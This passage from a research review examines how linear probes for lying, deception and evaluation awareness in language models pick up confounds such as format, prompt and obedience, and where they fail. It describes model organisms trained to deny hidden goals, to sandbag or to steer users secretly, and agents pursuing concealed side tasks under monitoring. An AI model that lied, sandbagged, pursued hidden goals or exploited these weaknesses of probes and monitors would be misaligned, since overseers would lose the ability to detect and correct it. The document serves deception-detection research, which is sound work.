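Devbunova used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model and matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and casual requests. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, but some rewrites accidentally contained answers. After Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe classified 94–95% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, up from 55–70%, so the leaked answers had been hiding part of the effect of format.

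The table shows the share of each group that the probes classified as tests at layer 24. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual requests, and the crossed probe was trained on all four groups.

| Group | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

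The results were similar at every other layer reported. When user requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout, the standard probe still classified almost all of them as real use. It was therefore responding to layout much more than to tone.

The 94.5% counts as an error only because Devbunova labels prompts by source. Real users rarely send questions with four lettered options, so that format is some evidence of a test, and sensitivity to it could be part of evaluation awareness. Given this result, though, the standard probe's accuracy can't be treated as evidence of anything beyond format.

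The experiment also doesn't establish that the crossed probe learned the "genuine context signal" described in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). All the casual test prompts were opening lines of dialogue from MuTual, a dataset for testing dialogue comprehension. These lines need not suggest a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise MuTual's style. It could also have identified the rewritten user requests by how DeepSeek phrases questions. Devbunova tested the crossed probe on a random fifth of the same data, which would preserve both shortcuts. The study also covers only one model, and Devbunova describes the MuTual group as an approximation.

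A 2026 forum post describes a probe trained to detect whether a model believed that someone was monitoring it. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00. Removing a single tag from the prompt lowered this to 0.50, while removing a random span of the same length hardly changed it. The author concluded that the probe was detecting the prompt's text instead of the model's belief.

The probe may have detected the tag rather than the model's belief about whether it was being monitored, but removing the tag cannot show this, because the model could also use the tag to infer monitoring. If nothing else differed between the two conditions, removing the tag made them identical, and even a perfect detector of the belief would have fallen to 0.50. A better test would give the model the same information in different words. A probe should then keep working if it detects the belief and fail if it detects the tag.

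### Text-only baselines

The easiest check is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and split as the probe. It should use words, short character sequences, length and any available metadata, because a weaker classifier can miss surface cues and give false reassurance. On XSTest, for example, a classifier using only length scored 0.508, but one using character sequences scored 0.728.

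If the text classifier matches the probe, the test set cannot show that the probe detects anything deeper than wording. The probe still might, but the analyst would need a harder test set to find out. If the probe does clearly better, the wording patterns that the classifier can learn do not fully explain the probe's score. The comparison applies only to that test set. On OR-Bench, Tsatsos measured advantages for the probes ranging from 0.03 to 0.20.

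Text classifiers also fail on unfamiliar data, so shortcuts are not unique to detectors that read activations. Fomin tested two published classifiers trained to detect prompt injection. One caught 0% of harmful requests and 8% of injections hidden in other material. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### Matched rewrites

Matched rewrites change the concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to the training data for their injection probes. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The table shows how often a logistic regression probe flagged each kind on new tasks in familiar applications, with medians over six models.

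| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| Standard + clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| Standard + clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Standard + look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Standard + both | 16% | 9% |

Each addition mainly removed the shortcut it was designed for. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding the twins, so the matching mattered more than the extra data. Before these additions, the standard evaluation gave all the probes almost perfect scores, so it could not distinguish good ones from bad ones.

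The improvement carried over only partly to new formats. After training on the full set, which included both kinds of match and some injections without formatting, the probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices in two other attack templates, compared with 11% in the template used for the look-alikes. In new applications, it flagged only 58% of injections written as plain text, compared with 89% for the same classifier trained on standard data. The share of look-alikes that a text-only classifier flagged in familiar applications also fell, from 81% to 4%, which is further evidence that the problem was in the data.

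Analysts need matched examples in the test set as well as the estimation set. The 16 pairs Heidari and colleagues used to estimate an evaluation awareness direction match in style, length and topic, but their test prompts from WildChat and benchmarks do not. If the direction has even a small component along one of those differences, that could raise the score.

### Crossed contrast sets

Sometimes an analyst cannot hold a confound fixed, because the concept has to appear in several formats. A crossed contrast set makes the confound equally common in both classes. Suppose a test context adds a vector c to the activations and benchmark format adds a vector f. If a share p₁ of the test prompts and a share p₀ of the deployment prompts have benchmark format, the difference of means is

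v = c + (p₁ − p₀)f

In the standard contrast, p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 0, so v contains all of f. In a balanced crossed set, p₁ equals p₀ and f cancels. If 80% of the tests but only 20% of the deployment prompts have benchmark format, 60% of f remains. The analyst must therefore balance the four combinations of context and format, or average each one separately before subtracting. If format changes the effect of context, v contains the average effect over the two formats, which may suit neither well.

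Crossing removes only the confounds that the analyst crosses. If each group comes from a single source, the probe can still learn to recognise the sources. A stronger version of Devbunova's experiment would draw casual test prompts from several datasets and use several models for the rewrites, then test the probe on a dataset and a rewriting model not used in training.

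## What lie and deception probes learn besides lying

Lying means stating something one believes to be false, so a contrast set for lying has to control what the model believes as well as what it writes. Researchers can't observe those beliefs directly. And because models rarely lie in tests unless something pushes them to, the two halves of the contrast set also differ in whatever researchers used to produce the lies.

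### How researchers produce lies

The simplest method uses true and false statements instead of real lies. Researchers record the model's activations as it processes statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and the same sentence with "South Africa". The false statements are usually less probable, a confound that Marks and Tegmark examined by inserting "not". In a chat, obedience is a second confound. If the user asks for a fact and the researcher supplies a false statement as the model's reply, the reply also fails to do what the user asked.

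Another method keeps the statement fixed and changes the instruction. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the honesty prompts of *Representation Engineering*, in which the same true reply follows an honest or a dishonest instruction. It leaves out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the words that would make the claim true or false. The label can still be read entirely from the instruction, though not from the wording of the reply.

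In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction probe on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets and was 0.374 on one part of MASK, where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it knows. They also cite work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. When they trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. The activations therefore separate the classes, though confounds within each dataset would also have helped these probes.

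In role-play, researchers give the model a character with a reason to lie or to tell the truth, so the story and the character's beliefs can also predict the label. *Rift* (2026) took all its lies from prompts that open with an invitation to play a fiction game, and all its honest answers from short, direct questions. It trained a probe on geography and tested it on science and history, but the two prompt formats were the same in every subject. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to tell the formats apart.

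A fourth method is to ask the model about its answer afterwards. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, instructed models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They asked which country a city is in, then asked whether the model had lied, and trained a probe on the activation at the "yes" or "no". Because they discarded false confessions, every "yes" in the training data follows a lie, so the probe can partly predict the label from the word alone.

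### The same answers under one prompt

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on falsehoods that models produced in role-play. They wrote 15 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), each giving the model a persona whose beliefs contradict known facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of the Star Trek universe. The prompts describe the persona but don't tell the model how to answer.

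Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly as the persona, and one researcher checked every answer by hand.

In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. Most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But a probe could score perfectly by detecting only the system prompt, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. In the second test, both answers follow the persona prompt.

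| Contrast the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instructions, *Representation Engineering* | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Instructions, Goldowsky-Dill | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-played characters, Goldowsky-Dill | 0.941 | 0.819 |
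| "Did you lie?" follow-up, Cooney | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompts, DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |

The Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and the Cooney probe from 0.901 to 0.328, so both tended to score the falsehood as the more honest answer. The drops were even larger on the Gemma models, where the *Representation Engineering* probe fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3 and the Cooney probe from 1.000 to 0.171 on Gemma 4.

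The two probes that stayed near 0.9 on Llama were both trained on true and false replies to the same prompts, as one would expect if the prompt confound caused much of the failure. Training on DolusChat, a dataset of 129,776 replies, also gave good results on both Gemma models (0.934 and 0.955), but the probe trained on statements in chat format scored 0.215 on Gemma 4.

Unfamiliar text alone does not explain why the Cooney probe and the Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe failed. The model would not normally have written the true answers after a persona prompt, and unfamiliar text might disturb any probe, so von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answers are the unfamiliar ones. The Cooney probe then scored 0.991 and the Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe 0.819.

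### Likelihood, persona belief and obedience

After a persona prompt, the false answer is usually more probable than the true one, matches the persona's belief and follows the prompt. Three further tests separate each of these properties from whether the answer is true.

The likelihood test is a game in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer in every test pair. The persona-belief test uses characters such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. In the compliance test, the prompt requires a sum in a particular format. For example, if the format is square brackets and the question is "What is 7+6?", the test pairs a correct reply that breaks the rule, (13), with a wrong reply that follows it, [11].

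| Contrast the probe learned from (Llama) | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions, *Representation Engineering* | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions, Goldowsky-Dill | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-played characters, Goldowsky-Dill | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
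| "Did you lie?" follow-up, Cooney | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompts, DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

These results show what can mislead each probe, but they explain the failures under a shared prompt less well. The DolusChat probe has the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032, yet it did best of the nine when both answers followed the persona prompt. Across all nine probes, the rank correlation between those two scores is only about −0.2. On Gemma 4, the Cooney probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests but 0.171 under a shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain. The tests may also be too narrow, because following a rule about brackets doesn't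 necessarily resemble staying in character.

### Training on truths that disobey

To remove these confounds, von Klinski and colleagues changed the training data. They began with true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, then added questions with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer. In one example, the instruction is to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest although it disobeys the prompt. The model assigns it less than 1% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

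A logistic regression probe trained on this data scored 0.980 on Llama with separate prompts, 0.976 with shared prompts and 1.000 on each confound test. With shared prompts, it scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

On Llama, much of the improvement came from having the new probe read the token that ends the reply. Moving the plain-text statement probe to that token raised its shared-prompt score from 0.607 to 0.898 without any new training data. Adding the disobedient examples then raised the chat version's score from 0.885 to 0.975 and its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. These examples probably mattered more on Gemma, where the chat version without them scored only 0.668 and 0.215 with shared prompts.

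The perfect confound scores are weak evidence, because the researchers designed the training set to counter the same confounds. The shared-prompt test is more independent, since it uses full sentences from personas that are absent from the training data. But it also contrasts truth with likelihood and obedience, which the new examples train the probe to ignore. The Cooney probe on Gemma 4 passed the three confound tests and failed a fourth, and the same could happen to the new probe. A test designed by people who did not know how the new probe's training set was built would be stronger.

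The new probe also scored below its average in some cases, such as 0.693 for the British wizard persona on Gemma 3 with shared prompts. All the questions concern general knowledge, so the results may not extend to lies about a model's own actions or goals.

### Whose belief counts

Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, because a false answer can harm the user whatever led the model to give it. If they defined a lie by the persona's belief instead, every label in the shared-prompt test would flip, and each AUROC would become 1 minus its current value. The Cooney probe's 0.171 on Gemma 4 would become 0.829, and the new probe's 0.988 would become 0.012. A score far below 0.5 therefore means that a probe is tracking something other than the default belief, possibly the persona's belief.

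Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is unclear whether role-play is deception, since an actor's audience knows that the false statements are fiction. When a MASK prompt had Gemini 2.5 Pro guard a secret facility and report to the President, it described itself snapping to attention before it lied, as if writing a story. After MASK prompts, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. But a prompt stating that it was Qwen, another company's model, was very hard to undo, and Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed the model's beliefs. The same kind of false statement could therefore be role-play or a sincere mistake, depending on the prompt.

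Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to look for such changes. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers in the style of historical figures raised the scores of falsehoods those figures believed by only 0.05. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of some falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, by 0.28. This suggests that role-play mostly leaves the default belief unchanged, which supports using that belief for the labels.

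But for all 15 historical personas, a system prompt that set up the persona raised the scores of falsehoods the persona would believe, relative to falsehoods on the same topics that it would reject. The activations apparently contain information about both beliefs, so a contrast set in which the two always agree does not determine which one a probe will follow. These measurements are limited because a truth probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds, and because the statements were in the user's message, so the model was not asserting them.

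### Lies without an instruction to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors worked better on models with greater general capability. However, every question was paired with one prompt that encourages honesty and another that encourages lying, so the prompt again predicts the label. Detection may have improved only because more capable models represent the instruction more clearly.

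They then trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw for study. These models are not prompted to lie. One of them assumes that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. It states the belief in its written reasoning before the denial, and the researchers discarded answers without such evidence.

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
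|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. Both probes kept some ability to rank the answers, so part of the lost accuracy comes from thresholds that no longer fit. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies visible in that reasoning.

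The two probes failed for different reasons. When the secret about gender came from a system prompt instead of fine-tuning, the instruction probe's accuracy was still 0.50, whereas the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85. The instruction probe apparently could not detect this kind of lie at all, while fine-tuning is the more likely cause of the other probe's decline.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the instruction probe caught 96% of deceptive role-play answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues also found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector averages scores over whole answers. With the threshold set from whole answers, the probe caught 73.2% of them.

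The labels are also in doubt, because model organisms built on Llama 3.3 70B may lack accurate information about their own behaviour. Without training in any hidden behaviour, Llama falsely confessed to four kinds on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them. The new organisms provide better evidence of belief. In 78% of tests on situations absent from their training, those built on Qwen 3.6 assumed the gender they had been trained to assume. But the written reasoning used as evidence of belief was also part of the training data, so it might not reflect how the model reached its answer.

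### Training on many kinds of falsehood

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results, using probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. To avoid guessing at beliefs, the researchers mostly used statements that contradict something established earlier in the transcript. In many transcripts, a true or false reply is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which also gets a true or false answer. All four combinations occur, as in any crossed contrast set, so neither the earlier lie nor the word "yes" necessarily predicts the label. The researchers also balanced length and the number of messages.

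The tests used software agents, some of which were instructed to complete a hidden side task that the user had not requested. The probes' best AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two sets of simulated tasks. Language models that monitored only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. At a 1% false-alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

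The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because they read the agent's activations, which can reflect the system prompt's instruction to pursue a side task. The monitors could not see that prompt. The negative examples partly control for this, because they include steps from the same episodes before the side task began, and a probe that detected only the instruction would also flag those steps. But other negatives come from episodes without a side task, and the AUROC combines the two kinds. Scoring the probes only within side-task episodes, with a control for step number, would distinguish detecting the instruction from detecting the agent acting on it.

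In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, to compare denials of a goal the model has with denials of goals it lacks. The AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately fails at maths. These results are better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but the test included only cases in which a monitor of the written reasoning agreed with the label, and these cases may be easier to classify.

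This result did not require probes. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most complex probe.

Here too, the probe's performance depended on the persona. The eighth organism steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with free users. On denials of this goal, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 in the enterprise setting but only 0.75 in the free setting, where it caught 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona might not "believe" it has the goal, but an auditor who tested only that persona would still miss the goal.

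Detection on SHADE-Arena kept improving with more training data, up to the full set. On most of the larger models, simple linear probes scored within 0.05 of the complex ones, so varied data may matter more than a complex classifier. But on Kimi K3, the linear probe scored 0.89 and the two best designs scored 0.98.

### Keeping only the directions that transfer

If activations encode confounds as well as lying, restricting a probe to a few directions might remove some of the confounds. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe scored 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

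They then computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations and had a language model describe the examples at each end of every component. Keeping only the 19 components the language model rated most likely to transfer raised the scores to 0.881 and 0.662. A search that used labels from the new datasets reached 0.929 and 0.832 with about 15 components. Those figures are an upper bound, because an analyst facing an unfamiliar kind of deception has no such labels. The components most important to the original probe transferred no better than the full activations, as one would expect if the probe had learned features specific to role-play.

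Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, derived their components from a model's answers as eight deceptive personas, seven honest ones and a default assistant. Probes restricted to the top three components transferred better between most pairs of datasets but sometimes did worse within a single dataset. The study used only two small Llama models. Because these components preserve differences between personas by design, they could also make a probe more likely to follow a persona's belief. Testing such probes on true and false answers given under a single persona prompt would help settle this.

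### Which tokens to average

A forum post describes an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to find which tokens of a reply to average. The author trained probes on role-play and tested them on 912 sandbagging and honest replies to multiple-choice questions. The author then replaced each reply with a fixed sentence that kept only the selected answer.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original replies | AUROC, fixed sentence |
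|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same rewriting raised one score by 0.207 and lowered the other by 0.192. Depending on which tokens they used, an analyst could conclude that the original format had hurt or helped the probe. The experiment doesn't show which tokens are right, because each row uses a separately trained probe and the fixed sentence removes the reasoning the labels were based on.

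Natarajan and colleagues found that token choice had a much smaller effect, explaining 0.6% of the variance in AUROC across 2,000 probes on the Gemma model. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions had by far the largest effect, explaining 70.6%. They trained all their probes on short factual statements and compared only a few ways of selecting tokens from a reply. Token choice may matter more when the test replies have a different layout from the training replies, as in the forum experiment, or when the options include the token that ends the reply, which made a large difference to the statement probe on Llama.

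## How the wording of the contrast prompts changes the direction

To estimate a direction for evaluation awareness, an analyst needs some text that indicates a test and some that suggests ordinary use. Many texts fit each description, but most studies try only one kind. Heidari and colleagues, for example, use a single contrast, between talking to a real user and talking to an AI evaluator, to compare six models and several stages of training. The choice of text affects the direction much more than the choice of tasks does, and it can reverse a conclusion about whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

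### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Noël's experiment pairs each of six evaluation framings with each of six deployment framings and keeps the task text identical, so differences among the 36 resulting directions can only come from the framing. One evaluation framing describes a trial that an oversight team is monitoring. The deployment framings include a private everyday chat, an API that serves an application's users, and an agent partway through a job.

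Directions estimated from the same prompt pair on different halves of the tasks were nearly identical (a cosine of 0.9995), but directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. The gap was about as wide when Noël read only the last token (0.984 for the same pair, 0.352 for different pairs), so it doesn't arise merely because the framing's own tokens dominate an average over the prompt.

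Noël also split the variance of the directions. About 27% was common to all 36 pairs, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. If these parts are unrelated, two directions should have a cosine of about 0.67 when they share an evaluation framing, 0.59 when they share a deployment framing and 0.27 when they share neither. Each direction shares one framing with ten of the other 35, so the average should be 0.375, which matches the measured value exactly. For two research groups that each write both texts from scratch, 0.27 is therefore a better estimate of how similar their directions would be than the headline figure of 0.375.

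By the same arithmetic, averaging all 36 directions raises the cosine with their common part to 0.83, from 0.52 for a direction from a single pair. But the common part reflects anything that all the evaluation framings share and the deployment framings lack, such as words about supervision and grading, so it may not be evaluation awareness.

### Scores that rise or fall with model size

Noël scored the directions on the 400 test and deployment items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, taking the best layer and the better sign, as earlier studies had done. The table shows the AUROC for four Qwen2.5 models. Every row uses the monitored trial as the evaluation framing, and only the deployment framing changes.

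| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.670 | 0.676 | 0.689 | 0.717 | +0.94 |
| API serving an application | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.747 | 0.630 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.742 | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.688 | −0.82 |

An analyst would report that awareness grows with size after trying only the first framing, but that it shrinks after trying only the last. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

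With four models, a correlation near 1 can describe a very small effect. The +0.94 in the table corresponds to a rise of 0.047 in AUROC, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. The changes of sign could also be noise. For every evaluation framing, the trend was positive with some deployment framings and negative with others, but Noël calculates that random slopes would produce this pattern 83% of the time.

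Checking whether a framing pair's slope recurs on new items is a better test. Noël split the scoring items in half 20 times, and the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, which implies a reliability of 0.874 for the full set (2 × 0.776 / 1.776). The slopes are therefore mostly not noise from the choice of items. But both halves use the same four models, so this doesn't show that a framing pair with a rising trend in Qwen2.5 would also have one in another family.

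The correlations also ranged from negative to positive in two other families, from −0.622 to +0.999 over six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 over four sizes of OLMo 2. Most correlations were positive in all three families (58% in Qwen2.5, 67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo 2). There may be a weak upward trend, but an analyst who used only one framing pair would get a negative correlation between one time in six and two times in five, depending on the family.

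### The dispute over scaling

Two studies disagree about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues reported that it follows a power law and proposed using this law to forecast the behaviour of larger models. The correlation between their scores and log size is +0.60. Manek tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5, and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion, while in Qwen2.5 it rose, fell and partly recovered. Across all 11 of Manek's models, the correlation with log size is about −0.55, but it weakens to about −0.20 without the smallest Llama and the largest Gemma.

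Both correlations lie inside the range that Noël produced by changing only the framing, and Noël concludes that the disagreement is an effect of wording. But both studies estimated their directions from the same unmodified 203 questions, written by Nguyen and colleagues, so different contrast wording cannot explain why the two trends have opposite signs. The factorial experiment does show that either trend might disappear or reverse under another wording, so neither study establishes how awareness changes with size.

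More likely causes of the disagreement are differences in the models, the prompt formatting and the layout of the score files. The studies' main analyses have no model in common. Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS, while Manek used Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran one GPT-OSS model with three chat templates, the default template gave a much higher score than the other two. Noël found that two of the released score files store layers and items in the opposite order to the rest, and that the sign of a published trend depends on which order is right.

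The dispute also involves Qwen, which Chaudhary and colleagues excluded because its small models' high scores suggested contamination with benchmark data. Manek tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 60% of each of 50 test items and comparing its continuation with the original text. The overlap was low for every model, and no higher for Qwen than for the others. In Noël's experiment, small Qwen models outscored large ones under 18 of the 36 framing pairs. Contamination should raise a model's score under any framing, so this pattern is some evidence against contamination, although its effect could depend on the wording.

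Manek also asked the models directly whether each item came from a test. Accuracy fell from 77% in the smallest Gemma model to 51% in the largest, and showed no steady trend in Qwen. This measure does not use the contrast set, but it depends on the wording of the question, which Manek did not vary.

### Splitting a score's variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with measurements that depend on choices the researcher could have made differently. It separates the thing being compared, here the model, from the conditions of measurement, called facets, such as the framing and the test items. An analyst measures every model under every combination of conditions and estimates how much of the variance in the scores comes from the models, from each facet and from their interactions.

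The interactions between framing and model matter most for a ranking. A framing that raises every model's score by 0.05 leaves the order of the models unchanged, but one that raises the small models' scores and lowers the large ones' can change it.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the theory with simulated data in which language models grade 120 short texts. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a reliability of about 0.93, but the reliability of a single run was 0.74 once other acceptable prompts and models counted as sources of error. Running the same combination five times raised this to 0.78, whereas four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Repeating runs under one condition doesn't measure the error that comes from the condition itself. The cosine of 0.9995 between halves of Noël's tasks has the same limitation.

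In Noël's main design, differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The ranking of the models varied widely from one framing pair to another. Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no overall agreement among rankings and 1 when they are identical, was 0.066.

### Why more framings help and more items hardly do

Suppose an analyst averages each model's score over k framing pairs and n blocks of items. The reliability of the resulting ranking is

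reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

where M is the variance between models, F the variance from framings that affect models differently, I the same for items, and R the remainder. Adding framings shrinks F and R, and adding items shrinks I and R. A reliability of 1 would mean that any other choice of framings and items gives the same ranking, and researchers commonly ask for 0.80.

Noël's results give the sizes of these terms when M is set to 1. The reliability of a single framing pair with unlimited items is then 1 / (1 + F). Noël puts this at 0.021, so F is about 46. Noël also found that F is 13.4 times I, so I is about 3.4. The reported reliability for one framing pair and one block is 0.018, which leaves about 5 for R.

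| Framing pairs | Item blocks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4 (all of Noël's items) | 0.020 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.021 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

With one framing pair, collecting more items does not reduce the 46 in the denominator. With unlimited framings, that term drops to zero and the ceiling becomes 1 / (1 + 3.4/4), or 0.54. The number of items starts to matter only then, and reaching 0.80 would still take more than three times as many items as Noël used.

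The formula treats the framing pairs as independent, but 36 pairs built from 12 texts contain less information than 36 pairs written separately. After accounting for this, Noël estimates the reliability of the full design to be 0.257.

### How many framings are enough

Noël estimates that about nine framing pairs would give a reliability of 0.80 if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Allowing for reused texts raises the requirement to 56 evaluation framings. The published AUROCs for the four Qwen2.5 models span a range of 0.102, but they come from a single contrast set, so that range includes the effect of its wording. When scores were averaged over 36 framing pairs, the range was only 0.023. With the variance Noël measured in Qwen2.5, reliability on the existing items would not reach 0.80 with any number of framings.

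The estimate of nine framing pairs has some support from OLMo 2, whose models differ more and where the measured variance alone gives a requirement of ten. Reliability with a single framing pair was 0.263 in OLMo 2 and 0.067 in Qwen3, both higher than in Qwen2.5 but still far below 0.80. With only four to six models per family, all these values are very uncertain, so nine is best treated as a rough minimum for comparing models.

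Reliability also depends on which models an analyst compares, and including a few extreme models can make almost any score look reliable. When Noël added a family of very small models, the reliability of a comparison between families under one framing pair rose from 0.00002 to 0.640, although the measurement had not improved. All the models in the new family had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so it had become hard to separate the effect of family from the effect of size.

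A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. In Kishore's simulation, all the graders rewarded length, and this shared bias raised reliability. Noël found a similar effect after subtracting the score a meaningless direction would get from each score. Reliability rose from 0.123 to 0.484 in a set of seven models, but two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below the meaningless direction on average, so the corrected score had become a more reliable measure of how badly the directions did.

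### Choices that papers leave out

Wording is one of several choices that can change the score. To reproduce the published method, Noël had to decide which layers to search, whether to skip blank tokens and the token that starts each text, whether to shorten long prompts, and how to encode line breaks, none of which the published descriptions specify. Noël tried 12 versions consistent with those descriptions, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. At one point in the project, changing only the line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

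These choices apparently affect models unequally, so they can change the rankings within a paper as well as comparisons between papers. Noël found a reliability of 0.526 with the version held fixed and 0.041 when generalising over versions as well. Most of this problem, unlike the problem of wording, is easy to solve because released code records the choices. But the code doesn't always record enough, as the two prompt formats in Manek's code show.

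### Which framings count as the same contrast

The size of the framing effect depends on which framings an analyst treats as interchangeable. Kishore warns that rewordings that change what is being measured are different instruments, and that including them inflates the error. Near-identical rewordings hide the error. The remedy is to define what is being measured first, vary only features that are irrelevant to that definition, and have two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent.

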